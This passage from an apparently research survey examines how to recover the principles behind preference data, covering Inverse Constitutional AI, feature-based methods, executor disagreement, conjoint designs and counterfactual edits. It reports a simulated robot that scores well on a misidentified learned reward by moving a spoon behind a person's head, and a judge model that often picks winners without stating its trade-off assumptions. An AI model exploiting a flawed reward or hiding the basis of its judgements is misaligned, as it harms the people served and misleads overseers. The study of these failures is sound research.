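The recovered wording also varied. In the run with the highest agreement, one principle named lemon ice cream. A middling run had a principle about offering a citrus flavour, and the worst run had one about suggesting a tangy treat. All three principles lead to the same choices on the ten pairs about ice cream. But in a choice between lime and raspberry, the citrus principle would favour lime, while the planted rule would favour neither.

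Findeis and colleagues describe the colour rule as green over blue, yet the best and the middling list both contain principles that favour blue. The best list reproduced 29 of the 30 choices, which would be very hard to explain if green had won all ten colour pairs. The paper does not comment on the discrepancy. Its data-generation prompts list the options as cat and dog, lemon and raspberry, and blue and green. The preferred option comes first in the other two pairs, so my best guess is that the description is wrong rather than the lists.

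The number of principles on a list also doesn't reliably show how many principles produced the choices. In a test on synthetic data with three planted rules, average agreement was 52% for lists of one principle, 75% for three, 87% for five and 90% for ten. Findeis and colleagues chose five because a list of three could not include all three rules if one entry was a duplicate or wrong.

### Tests on real and reversed choices

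The extracted lists did not improve agreement with the original AlpacaEval choices. GPT-4o already shares most of the annotators' preferences, so it agreed with 73% of their choices even without a list. With a list, it agreed with 68%. High agreement here would be weak evidence for a list, because the model could reach it while ignoring the list.

Reversing the choices makes the test harder, because the executor must go against its default choices. On 324 unseen pairs, GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed choices when given a list and 34% without one. The lists, which came from separate training pairs, clearly changed its behaviour.

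But anyone who knew that the choices were reversed could have done better by inverting GPT-4o's usual verdicts. This scored 72% on the smaller test set, against 66% for the lists, and would have scored about 66% on the larger one, against 61%. Findeis and colleagues point out that inversion works only for artificial cases like this one. They also suggest that a few contrary principles may bring out an "opposite persona" in the model, which then reverses its judgement even on pairs that the principles do not cover. If so, part of the 61% comes from the general message "prefer the worse response" rather than from the individual principles.

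The lists from different runs had little in common. For the original choices, the best list (72% agreement) included principles favouring redundant information, detailed context and practical examples. The worst list (63% agreement) included principles favouring a neutral tone, correct spelling and a sense of personal experience. The two lists shared only one principle, about problem-solving and critical thinking. For the reversed choices, the best and worst lists shared none. Each run used a different random sample of 65 training pairs, so some of this variation comes from the data and some from the method.

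The lists can contain opposite principles about length. Three of the six lists for the original choices included principles favouring verbose or redundant responses, while one list from AlpacaEval included a principle favouring concise ones. In a separate test on all 648 pairs, the annotator model, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, judged that the principle "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 80% of pairs, and the principle matched the choice in only 52% of those. "Contains redundant information" applied to about 47 pairs and matched the choice in 45% of them. This sample is too small to show that annotators disliked redundancy, but the result doesn't support the principle, which came top in two of the published lists.

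### Several lists, no proven cause

Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain a dataset equally well. They compare this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. They also warn that their method does not show that any principle caused the choices.

A case study by Findeis and colleagues illustrates the problem. An earlier study reported that people born in a certain region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually highly. To find out why, the researchers took 30 comparisons in which someone from this group preferred a response by Mistral-7b to one by another model. The lists of principles extracted from these comparisons mostly favoured concise responses. GPT-4o agreed with 77% of the choices when given these lists, compared with 58% without a list.

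However, Mistral-7b wrote the winning response in all 30 pairs, so any habit that sets its writing apart from other models' would predict the winner, whether or not the group cared about it. If Mistral-7b also used fewer semicolons, then "select the response with fewer semicolons" would have done well too. Comparisons that Mistral-7b lost would have tested such principles.

Findeis and colleagues argue that a list of principles can be useful even if those principles did not cause the annotators' choices. If "prefer verbose responses" reproduces many of the choices, a reward model trained on them may learn to prefer verbose responses, so it is worth inspecting the data for such patterns. But the absence of a harmful principle from the list does not show that the data are free of it, because it may have been left out when another principle explained the same comparisons.

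### Later ways of building the list

Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, used a different order, first grouping the comparisons and then asking a language model to name a principle for each group. The groups formed around topics instead of preferences. Such a scheme would probably put the bakery comparison with other questions about business plans, even if accuracy won in some and kindness in others. Kostolansky concluded that the approach had failed to extract a constitution.

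Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, kept the five steps but tried to improve two of them. They had noticed that many suggested principles were far too specific, such as one about engaging with the user's interest in a hot sauce called Sahawiq. They changed the prompt to ask for more general principles, and chose the principle closest to each group's centre instead of picking one at random.

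Once the groups are fixed, choosing the central principle in each gives the same answer every time, which makes the output more stable. This choice is a convention, as when software splits an undetermined weight evenly between two principles. It does not show that the comparisons favour the central wording over its neighbours.

In a further version, Henneking and Beger grouped comparisons by the difference between the two responses, measured separately for content, style and sentiment. They then gave the language model three similar comparisons at once and had it look for a shared principle, which should rule out explanations that fit only one of them. On comparisons selected for having a clear winner, agreement rose from 71% with the original method to 76%. On 500 ordinary comparisons about harmlessness, it rose from 60.65% to 60.75%. The executor judged each pair in both orders, so that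 gain is one judgement in 1,000. An irrelevant list about cats, colours and ice cream scored 56.6% on the same pairs, about four points below the best extracted list.

Henneking and Beger also asked a language model to rate how closely each extracted list resembled the planted one, on a scale from 1 to 10. The list from the original method scored 5.0, and the list from the version with grouped comparisons scored 5.4. But the planted list scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, so these ratings are not much help in deciding whether two differently worded lists are equivalent.

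*Democratic ICAI* (2026) gathers more explanations by having several simulated personas debate each comparison and collecting their competing reasons, rather than asking once why a response won. It derives principles from these reasons and passes them to a language model or a *decision tree*, which works through a series of questions and can apply different principles in different cases. In experiments on creative writing, the paper reports a more nuanced preference structure than the original method found.

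Collecting rival reasons makes the method less likely to settle on the first plausible explanation, but it does not identify which reason led the judge to choose as they did. The personas see the same choice as everyone else and can only propose explanations for it. A decision tree also adds freedom in how the reasons are combined, since it can represent priority orders and exceptions as well as simple votes.

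### Features learned before the choices

Movva and colleagues build their vocabulary from the responses alone, before they look at which ones won. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, the small neural network mentioned earlier, then rebuilds this difference from a few active features. It has 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. As with votes, a feature's sign shows which response has more of it.

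A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, then repeats this with different examples until it has five descriptions. Another model uses each description to vote on 300 more pairs, and the researchers keep the description whose votes correlate best with the feature. They discard a feature if none of its descriptions correlates significantly with it. They then enter the remaining features, one at a time, into the regressions described earlier.

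Sparsity can favor one vocabulary over another when both fit the choices equally well. Suppose most pairs differ in accuracy or in detail, but not both. Describing one of these pairs takes one active feature with accuracy and detail, but two with substance and economy. If most pairs instead differ in both accuracy and detail, substance and economy need only one. A sparse autoencoder would therefore tend to learn a different vocabulary from each dataset, even if the same judge made all the choices, because the result depends on how the responses vary and not on the judge's reasons.

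Real datasets show this dependence. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and its features mostly concern tone, style and whether a response engages with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, and its features concern content, such as whether a response discusses social justice or offers practical steps.

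The vocabulary may leave out some principles. In the 2026 version of the paper, Movva and colleagues note that text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether a response is correct, and they remove questions with objective answers partly for this reason. In the bakery example, the method might detect the difference in tone but not the missing wages. Any effect of accuracy would then show up in the coefficients of features that happen to occur with it. Without the control for length, features resembling length also appear among the apparent preferences.

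The separate regressions for each feature can also overstate the weights. If the more accurate response is always the more detailed one, our judge with weights of 3 and 1 prefers it with log-odds of 4, and a separate regression would give each principle a weight of 4. These coefficients are useful for finding patterns, but adding them would count the same influence twice.

Movva and colleagues also compared their features with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten from each method on each of five datasets. In separate analyses, 43 of their 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles had statistically significant coefficients. When they put both sets into the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. On Community Alignment, only one of the five previously significant principles remained significant. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, all eight previously significant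 principles remained significant, but only four of the eight features did. Whether a principle appears to matter therefore depends on what else is in the regression, and each method found something the other missed.

Researchers also have to choose how many features to use. Movva and colleagues report that using more than 32 made the features more redundant and barely improved predictions, so predictive accuracy gives little guidance on the number. An autoencoder also starts from random values, so a second training run could divide the same differences into different features. The paper's three main validations test whether the features predict choices, match annotators' explanations and seem useful to outside researchers, but they don't compare features from separate runs.

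Even a stable feature can have more than one reasonable name. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasise sustainability win 34 percentage points less often, although 75% of annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Movva and colleagues think the annotators were rejecting irrelevant advice. If so, "brings up something the user didn't ask about" would describe these pairs at least as well as "emphasises sustainability". The two names would lead to opposite predictions if a user asked how to travel with lower emissions.

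To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues selected 12 descriptions general enough to apply widely and had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset with them. They found that flippant jokes raise a response's chance of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in the Anthropic data. The comparison is reliable only if the model applied descriptions such as "a flippant joke" the same way to Reddit threads as to conversations with an assistant.

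## How far a written list fixes the decisions

Two researchers can agree on a list of principles and still get different choices from it, because they may interpret a principle differently or combine the principles' votes differently. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how often this happens when language models apply the list. They argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, so a test of the list also tests whatever applies it.

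### Discoverer, annotator and executor

The study separates three jobs that Inverse Constitutional AI can give to a single language model: the annotator model, the executor, and the *discoverer*, which reads comparisons and writes candidate principles.

Clifford and colleagues ran six models on each of three datasets. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1, and the datasets were AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena). For each model and dataset, they built a list of 30 principles from the model's candidates, repeatedly adding the one that most improved the accuracy of a simple majority vote on the training comparisons. They tested the resulting 18 lists on unseen comparisons, 128 from AlpacaEval and 400 from each of the other two datasets.

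They then applied each list in five ways. In the first, a language model read the list and the two responses and chose the better response overall. Majority vote chose the response with the most votes. Priority vote followed whichever applicable principle had been most accurate in training. The last two learned a rule from the training votes, one as a single decision tree and the other as a sum of many small trees.

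### One list, several executors

The table gives the average share of test choices that each executor reproduced. The refined lists come from an improved method described below. Guessing would score 50%, and most averages have a margin of error of about two points.

| Executor | Original lists | Refined lists |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
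| Sum of many small trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original lists, the language model and majority vote picked the same response in 73.4% of test comparisons. Given their accuracies, they would agree about 53% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them matches the recorded choice, so we can use their accuracies to calculate how often each one does. In 100 comparisons, both match the record on about 49, neither does on 24, only the language model does on 15, and only majority vote does on 11.

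The missing combination rule may not account for all of the 26.6% disagreement, because the two executors differ in other ways. The language model is not given the recorded votes. It evaluates the responses again, and its assessment of which response a principle favours may differ from the annotator model's. It may also have more information, because its instructions include a place for the user's prompt and the template for collecting votes does not. Unless the software put the prompt inside the text of each response, the annotator model had to assess which response "follows instruction format precisely" without being given the instruction.

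Majority vote and priority vote make a cleaner comparison because they use the same votes. They agreed on 83.4% of pairs, so changing only the rule changed about one decision in six. Majority vote weights all 30 principles equally, while priority vote lets a principle overrule all those below it. Yet their accuracies were 60.7% and 60.1%, a flat maximum like the one for test scores, so the recorded choices give almost no reason to prefer one weighting over the other.

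### Refined principles

Many of the original principles were too narrow or too vague to be much use. One list from AlpacaEval, for example, included a principle favouring "more specific hashtags". Clifford and colleagues tested each new candidate on up to 100 training comparisons and dropped it if it applied to too few of them or matched the recorded choice too rarely. The cutoffs were 2% to 4% for the first test and 55% to 60% for the second, depending on the model and dataset. Mediocre candidates that passed went back to the discoverer with examples of comparisons where they had matched the recorded choice and where they hadn't. The discoverer then rewrote them, usually by adding a condition. One rewritten principle favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

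Agreement between the language model and majority vote rose to 78.4%. Majority vote's accuracy rose by about four points and the language model's by one, which left majority vote almost as accurate as the language model. The share of comparisons that both got wrong stayed at 24%.

A better list may leave the executor less to decide, but some of the deciding may have moved to the annotator model. The annotator has to weigh detail against clarity to vote on a principle that favours complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". When detail and clarity were separate principles, the executor did that weighing. In the extreme case, executors given 30 principles that all amounted to "choose the better response" would agree almost perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the judge from the list.

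*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying written criteria without using human labels made AI models agree more with each other, but not with people. The refinement here, by contrast, used human choices, and majority vote got closer to those choices, so the gain is not just more agreement between models.

### Why small trees look like priority orders

A large enough decision tree can represent any combination rule. However, Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs an enormous number of endpoints, the points where it outputs a decision, to reproduce a majority vote exactly, so a tree may be a poor way to discover the rule.

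Suppose d principles always vote, and d is odd. An endpoint can choose the first response only if the path to it includes at least (d + 1)/2 votes for that response, because otherwise the remaining votes could overturn the result. That leaves at most (d − 1)/2 votes unchecked, so each such endpoint covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) vote patterns. The first response wins in half of all patterns, or 2^(d−1), so the tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints that choose it. With 29 principles, that is 16,384. A strict priority order over 30 principles needs only 61 endpoints in total, because the tree stops at the first principle that votes.

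Researchers keep decision trees small so that people can read them and so that they don't fit chance patterns. A small tree therefore tends to look like a priority order even when the judge counts votes. If a judge follows the majority of five equally important principles whose votes are unrelated, a tree limited to one principle predicts 69% of the judge's choices, and a tree limited to three predicts 81%. Both trees put one principle at the top, although it matters no more than the other four, and chance variation in the training data determines which one.

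With the refined lists, the fitted tree and priority vote agreed on 95.5% of test comparisons. This does not show that the labellers had a clear order of priorities, because the limit on size pushes trees towards that form whatever the labellers did. The single tree was also slightly less accurate than majority vote, while the sum of many small trees, which can approximate counting, matched majority vote's accuracy of 64.6%. Before inferring a priority order from a fitted tree, a researcher should fit a tree of the same size to simulated choices from a judge who counts votes, and check whether a similar order appears.

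### One principle, several annotator models

All of these executors except the language model take the votes as given. To test how much the votes depend on the annotator model, Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply 60 of the original principles, ten from each discoverer. In 82.8% of cases, two models agreed on whether a principle applied. When both marked it as applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time. (The paper's summary gives 73.0%, which is the figure for refined principles in its tables.)

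When the researchers ran the same model twice on the same principles, its votes also differed, on average 19.5% of the time, even though they had set the models to vary their output as little as possible. Two different models disagree on 27.8% of votes, so on these averages, about 70% of the disagreement between models would remain even if they all applied the principles the same way.

The instructions may explain some of this inconsistency, because they required the annotator model to be decisive and, when uncertain, to choose the response that fit better overall. Some of its votes may therefore be close to random, like those of people who have to choose when they have no preference.

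The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average. Pairs that include it agreed on about 66% of votes, and the other pairs on about 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed on 79.9%, which is close to the average rate at which a model repeats its own votes.

Unstable votes distort the weights as well as the choices. Suppose a principle, read correctly, matches the judge's choice 80% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1.39 if nothing else affects the choice. If the annotator model gets 11% of the votes wrong at random, its repeated votes would agree about 80% of the time, the match would fall to 73%, and the fitted weight would fall to about 1.0. A principle that is hard to apply will therefore seem less important than an equally important one that is easy to apply.

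### Two lists with the same score

Which model writes the list also matters. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini each wrote a list of principles from the PRISM comparisons and then used their own list to reconstruct the test choices. DeepSeek reproduced 65.7% of them and GPT-4o-mini 66.0%.

The first ten principles on the two lists have little in common. DeepSeek's include choosing the response that "focuses on interpersonal relationships context" and the one that "fully embodies the character's traits". GPT-4o-mini's include choosing the one that "includes practical cashflow management advice" and the one that "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures".

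Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were so close. This is a small problem, since all six models scored between 65.7% and 70.3% on PRISM and close matches were easy to find. A bigger problem is that two systems with equal scores can make different choices. If each gets about 66% right, they could agree with each other on as few as 32% of comparisons. The example shows that the score doesn't single out one list, but not that the two lists are observationally equivalent.

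The tie is also between two models, each using a different list, so we can learn little from it about the lists alone. With majority vote as the executor, DeepSeek's list scored 65.2% and the other scored 60.8%. The gap could be chance with 400 comparisons, but DeepSeek's list may describe the choices better, and GPT-4o-mini may have made up the difference with its own judgement.

### How much the executor supplies by itself

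Principles about cash flow or failed recipes can apply to very few conversations. On average, an original principle applied to 17% of test comparisons, so only about five of the 30 applied to a typical pair. In 15 of the 18 lists, at least half of the principles applied to fewer than 10% of comparisons, and in one list at least half applied to none. Refinement raised the average to 50%. The averages are safer to rely on than the figures for individual models, which are inconsistent between the paper's training and test tables.

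The language model has to choose a response even when no principle applies. Findeis and colleagues told their model to choose at random then, but the instructions here are only to pick the response that is better overall. A model trained to recognise good responses can do that without using the list.

Other results suggest that the lists gave the language model little help. The researchers chose the principles to fit the training comparisons, and the accuracy of majority vote fell from 69.5% on those comparisons to 60.7% on the test set. The language model's accuracy fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. When the researchers instead chose the principles with the highest individual scores, the lists became more repetitive, but the language model's test accuracy was almost the same, at 64.1%.

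Clifford and colleagues do not report how the same model performs on the same comparisons without a list, which would show how much the list contributes. If GPT-4o-mini reproduced 64% of the PRISM choices without one, the list would account for about two points of its 66%, whereas if it reproduced 50%, the list would account for 16. They also do not report a run with an irrelevant list, which would be useful because any list changes the prompt and may change the model's behaviour.

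In the larger AlpacaEval test from the previous section, GPT-4o would have matched about 66% of the original choices without a list. In the new study, GPT-4o scored 64.1% on AlpacaEval with its original list and 68.0% with its refined one. The samples and prompts differ, and 128 comparisons leave a margin of error of about eight points, so these results are not evidence that either list helped. On other data, Henneking and Beger's irrelevant list came within about four points of their best extracted one.

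Findeis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with another group's list. Besides the group that liked Mistral-7b, they studied 80 comparisons in which people from another region rejected a response by Llama-2-7b. GPT-4o matched 57% of these choices without a list and 61% with the group's own list, even though that list came from the same 80 comparisons. It matched only 38% with the other group's list, which mostly favoured concise responses. So a list can change an executor's choices a great deal, but the right list may add little when the executor already shares many of the judge's preferences.

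Reversing a principle is an even stricter test, since a judge that follows the text should reverse its choice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried this on 1,000 health conversations, where an AI model had to decide whether a response met a written criterion. When the criterion was reversed, Google's Gemma changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases and Meta's Llama in 32.2%.

### What stronger models change

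The six models that Clifford and colleagues tested are well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model might read and apply a list more reliably. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6.1-sol, on pairs of responses to simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. A program had scored each response on five yes-or-no criteria, including correctness, completeness and concision. In 200 of the pairs, each response met at least one criterion that the other failed, and the researchers showed the model each of these pairs in both orders.

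When the instructions didn't explain how to trade off the criteria, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 176 of 400 cases. In 119 of those, it didn't mention the assumption behind its choice. When the instructions said to pick a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, it never picked a winner in a conflict. Under both sets of instructions, it correctly handled every pair without a conflict.

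Weaker models sometimes broke the rule even when it was explicit. Pan and colleagues gave six of them the exact votes and told them not to count criteria, but they still picked winners in 9% to 81% of conflicts. Whenever a model picked the same response after the two swapped places, that response was better on more criteria, so these models were deciding by majority vote. In a related test on every possible pattern of votes, letting models reason step by step before answering almost eliminated such violations.

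However, better reasoning did not settle which response was better on each criterion. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of ordinary responses on which four people had agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. The explicit rule required GPT-6.1-sol to decline to pick a winner for these pairs, but it picked one in 16 of 45 valid answers. Each time, it had found no conflict between the criteria and then applied the rule correctly.

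## Comparisons and interventions that separate rival weights

When several explanations fit a set of comparisons equally well, a researcher who can still question the judge should work out what each explanation predicts for new comparisons, then ask the judge about those where the predictions differ most.

### Choosing pairs on which the rivals disagree

The file on accuracy, detail and kindness fit any weights of the form t for accuracy, 1.5 − t for detail and 0.5 for kindness. It lacked pairs in which a short accurate answer is paired with a detailed but less accurate one. For such a pair, the log-odds of choosing the accurate answer are t − (1.5 − t), or 2t − 1.5. Suppose the researcher collects these pairs and the judge picks the accurate answer 62% of the time. The log-odds of 62% are 0.49, so t is about 1.0 and the weights are about 1.0 for accuracy, 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for kindness.

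A finite sample can only narrow the weight on accuracy to a range. After 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 52% to 72%, which puts the weight between 0.8 and 1.2. After 400 labels, the range is 0.9 to 1.1.

The same approach works when the combination rule is in doubt. The weighted sum and the random draw from the earlier example predict 74% and 62.5% for pairs in which only kindness votes, and 87% and 82.5% for pairs in which only accuracy does. The number of labels needed to tell a rate p₀ from a rate p₁ is roughly

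n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

for a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the random draw as the hypothesis to reject, this gives about 130 labels for pairs where kindness votes alone and about 540 where accuracy does. With the weighted sum as the hypothesis to reject, it gives about 120 and 490. The earlier figures of 70 and 300 only put the expected result two standard errors away, and a study of that size would miss the difference about half the time.

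The number of labels needed to tell two choice rates apart depends on the rates themselves as well as the gap between them, because choices are noisiest near 50%. Telling 90% from 95% takes about 240 labels, while telling 50% from 55% takes about 780.

Asking about a different kind of option can sometimes separate rival weights. Questions about one parcel at a time could not distinguish Flanigan and Si's nearly egalitarian judge from the one who cares only about family. The researcher could instead ask both judges to compare two complete policies, one that gives Ana and Ben a parcel each and one that gives Ana both. If the same logistic formula applies to policies, the egalitarian judge picks the even split almost every time and the other judge picks it 12% of the time, so a few answers would be enough to tell them apart.

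Telling other rivals apart, such as a divided population and an undecided one, requires the repeated labels and the option to abstain covered earlier. Two vocabularies that agree on every possible pair still cannot be told apart.

### Letting each answer pick the next question

With hundreds of plausible weightings, a researcher can let a program choose the questions, as Flanigan and Si did in their simulations. Their program gave each question a score for how much its answer should reduce the uncertainty about the weights:

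score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. It is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty.

If the three weightings in the table for the accuracy file are equally likely, their predictions for the pair that sets accuracy against detail are 82%, 18% and 99%. The average prediction is 66%, which has an uncertainty of 0.922 bits, while the three separate predictions have an average uncertainty of 0.486 bits. The score is the difference, 0.436 bits. For a pair in which only kindness favors either response, all three weightings predict 62%. The uncertainty is higher, at 0.96 bits, but the score is zero because all of it comes from noise in the judge's choices. A program that selected the pairs with the most uncertain predictions would waste labels on pairs like this.

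The method compares only the explanations the researcher has listed. If the list contains only weighted sums, the program won't search for pairs that would reveal a random draw, so the list also needs to include rival combination rules.

How accurately the chosen questions recover the weights also depends on how people answer them. When Flanigan and Si made simulated people choose even when torn or indifferent, the errors in the estimated weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When the simulated people resolved hard cases by their strongest priority, the learner overstated that priority in 38 of 40 runs. Decisions based on the estimated weights still lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value on average, another example of the flat maximum. But the worst single decision lost 17% to 39%.

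### Varying the qualities independently

A *factorial design* instead chooses the comparisons in advance so that no two qualities are correlated. If accuracy, detail and kindness can each be present or absent, there are eight kinds of response. Pairing these at random produces some comparisons in which the responses differ in only one quality, some in which several principles favor the same response, and some in which the principles favor different responses.

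*Conjoint analysis* applies this idea to options with many attributes. Market researchers have used it since the 1970s, and Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, developed a randomised version for political science. In one of their experiments, 311 people each saw six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates and chose one candidate from each pair. The candidates were described by eight attributes, including religion, profession and age. There were 186,624 possible candidates, and the participants saw at most 3,732 of them. This was enough to estimate the average effect of each attribute because the researchers generated the profiles at random, so candidates with and without military service, for instance, were alike on average in every other respect.

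The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration, which changed an immigrant's name, face and country of origin together. That experiment showed that the three changes combined had an effect, but not which of them were responsible.

Hainmueller and colleagues estimate the *average marginal component effect*. For kindness, this is the change in the probability that the judge picks a response when that response goes from unkind to kind, averaged over its other qualities and the qualities of its competitor. The estimate is valid whether the judge adds up weights, follows a strict priority order or uses some other rule.

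But an average effect can depend on the mix of responses, so it can't be read as a weight. Consider an additive judge with a weight of 3 on accuracy and 1 on kindness. If all the responses are equally accurate, making a response kind raises its chance of being chosen by 23 percentage points. If half of the responses are accurate and half are not, independently of kindness, the average effect is only 14 points, because accuracy often decides the choice on its own. Fitting the additive model would recover a kindness weight of 1 in both cases, but that relies on the additive model being true. Average effects don't require that assumption, so they can be used to test it. For the random-draw judge, by contrast, kindness adds 12.5 points in every mix.

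Randomisation also helps with Kagan's objection to matched pairs, since it lets researchers measure the effect of kindness among accurate and inaccurate responses separately, rather than in a single pair. It cannot do this for combinations the researcher leaves out. In a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded implausible profiles, such as doctors without a college education, and they point out that researchers cannot then analyse effects involving those profiles without further assumptions.

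Their method assumes that earlier questions do not affect later answers. A labeller who remembers giving the last parcel to Ana would violate this assumption. Researchers can check for this by comparing answers to the first question with answers to later ones.

Such a design is much harder with free text. A computer can set a candidate's age independently of the candidate's religion, but somebody has to write a response that is accurate, kind and short on detail. Some combinations are also rare. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of responses that are both complete and succinct, since complete answers usually need elaboration. The researcher also has to know which qualities matter before varying them, and any quality left out may still vary along with one that was included.

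### Learning from qualities that occur together

Most preference datasets are not designed to separate rival weights. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes preference learning as a causal study in which the pair of responses is the treatment and the choice is the outcome. It notes that the process that produces the data is often selective, which makes it hard to identify what caused the choices.

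Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy reward models lose when two qualities are correlated in the training data. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated artificial choices using a rule that gives truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following ¾. The reward models received only the texts and the choices. The table shows how often they predicted new choices correctly at different levels of correlation.

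| Correlation in training | New pairs of the same kind | New pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changes, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. The correlation explains only part of the drop on unfamiliar pairs. The gap is 4.8 points when the training data have no correlation and 8.1 points at a correlation of 0.6, so the correlation accounts for roughly 3 points. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

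Differences between labellers can also be mistaken for differences between prompts, because in many datasets users write the prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts may ask more specialised questions and also like technical answers more, so a model trained on their choices could attribute the preference to the topic rather than to the experts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a similar case in which one group of labellers judged helpfulness and another judged harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, three different reward models all predicted a group's preferences on the other type with less than 55% accuracy. Mixing the prompts raised accuracy, as did a training method that discourages a model from encoding the labeller's objective in its representation of the text. Assigning prompts to labellers at random during data collection would remove this confounding.

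*Causal confusion* means learning to rely on features that merely accompany the real cause. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots so that they could compute the true reward and generate choices from it. They trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks, then trained a robot to score well according to that model.

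| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot's spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front in the training data, so a reward for getting closer to the mouth and a reward for moving further in the same direction gave similar scores. The reward model learned something like the second, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward scored this behaviour higher than successful feeding, so the failure came from the reward rather than the robot's training.

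The 52,326 comparisons provided less information than their number suggests. That is exactly the number of ways to pair 324 robot runs, so the researchers probably compared every run with every other. Few if any of those runs would have included a spoon behind the head. Comparing a run that did with successful feeding would have done more to separate the two rewards than thousands of further comparisons among runs where the spoon approached from the front.

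Noisy choices made the problem worse in these experiments, even when the errors followed the logistic formula. The earlier result that such errors are informative assumed unlimited comparisons covering every possible stretch of behaviour. Tien and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input generally helped, but it did not help with feeding, because the misleading feature there, distance to the mouth, is relevant.

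Training can produce the cases on which rival rewards disagree. One practical remedy is therefore to train a system on the current reward, show the judge what it does, and add the resulting comparisons to the preference data. Tien and colleagues recommend research on such methods but explored them only briefly.

### Editing one quality at a time

A researcher can edit a text response to change one quality. If the edit makes the response kinder and changes nothing else, then in the additive model the judge's log-odds of preferring the edited version to the original equal the weight on kindness. With a reward model, the researcher can compute this value directly as the difference between the two responses' scores.

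Some edits change only the feature being tested. For example, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) swaps the order of two responses, without changing their text, to see whether an AI judge favours whichever comes first. Testing most interesting qualities, however, requires rewriting the responses. The only practical way to do this at scale is to ask a language model, which often changes other things as well. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats perfect rewrites as unattainable and uses language-model rewrites as approximations.

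Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how much an imperfect edit can distort the measured effect of an attribute on a reward model's score, and proposed a correction. One of their tests checked whether starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it presumably does not. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, starting with "It", scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

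Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, asking GPT-4o to make the new version start with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set of reviews, the double-rewrite estimates stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the single rewrite and a simple comparison of average scores became less accurate. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

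Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions, one of which is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is rewriting, so those corrections cancel out, but changes in length may not. If GPT-4o adds words whenever it makes a response kinder and cuts them whenever it makes one blunter, the two rewritten versions also differ in length. If the kinder version is 80 words longer and each word adds 0.002 to the judge's log-odds, the estimated effect of kindness is 0.16 too high, and more rewrites of the same kind will not reduce the error.

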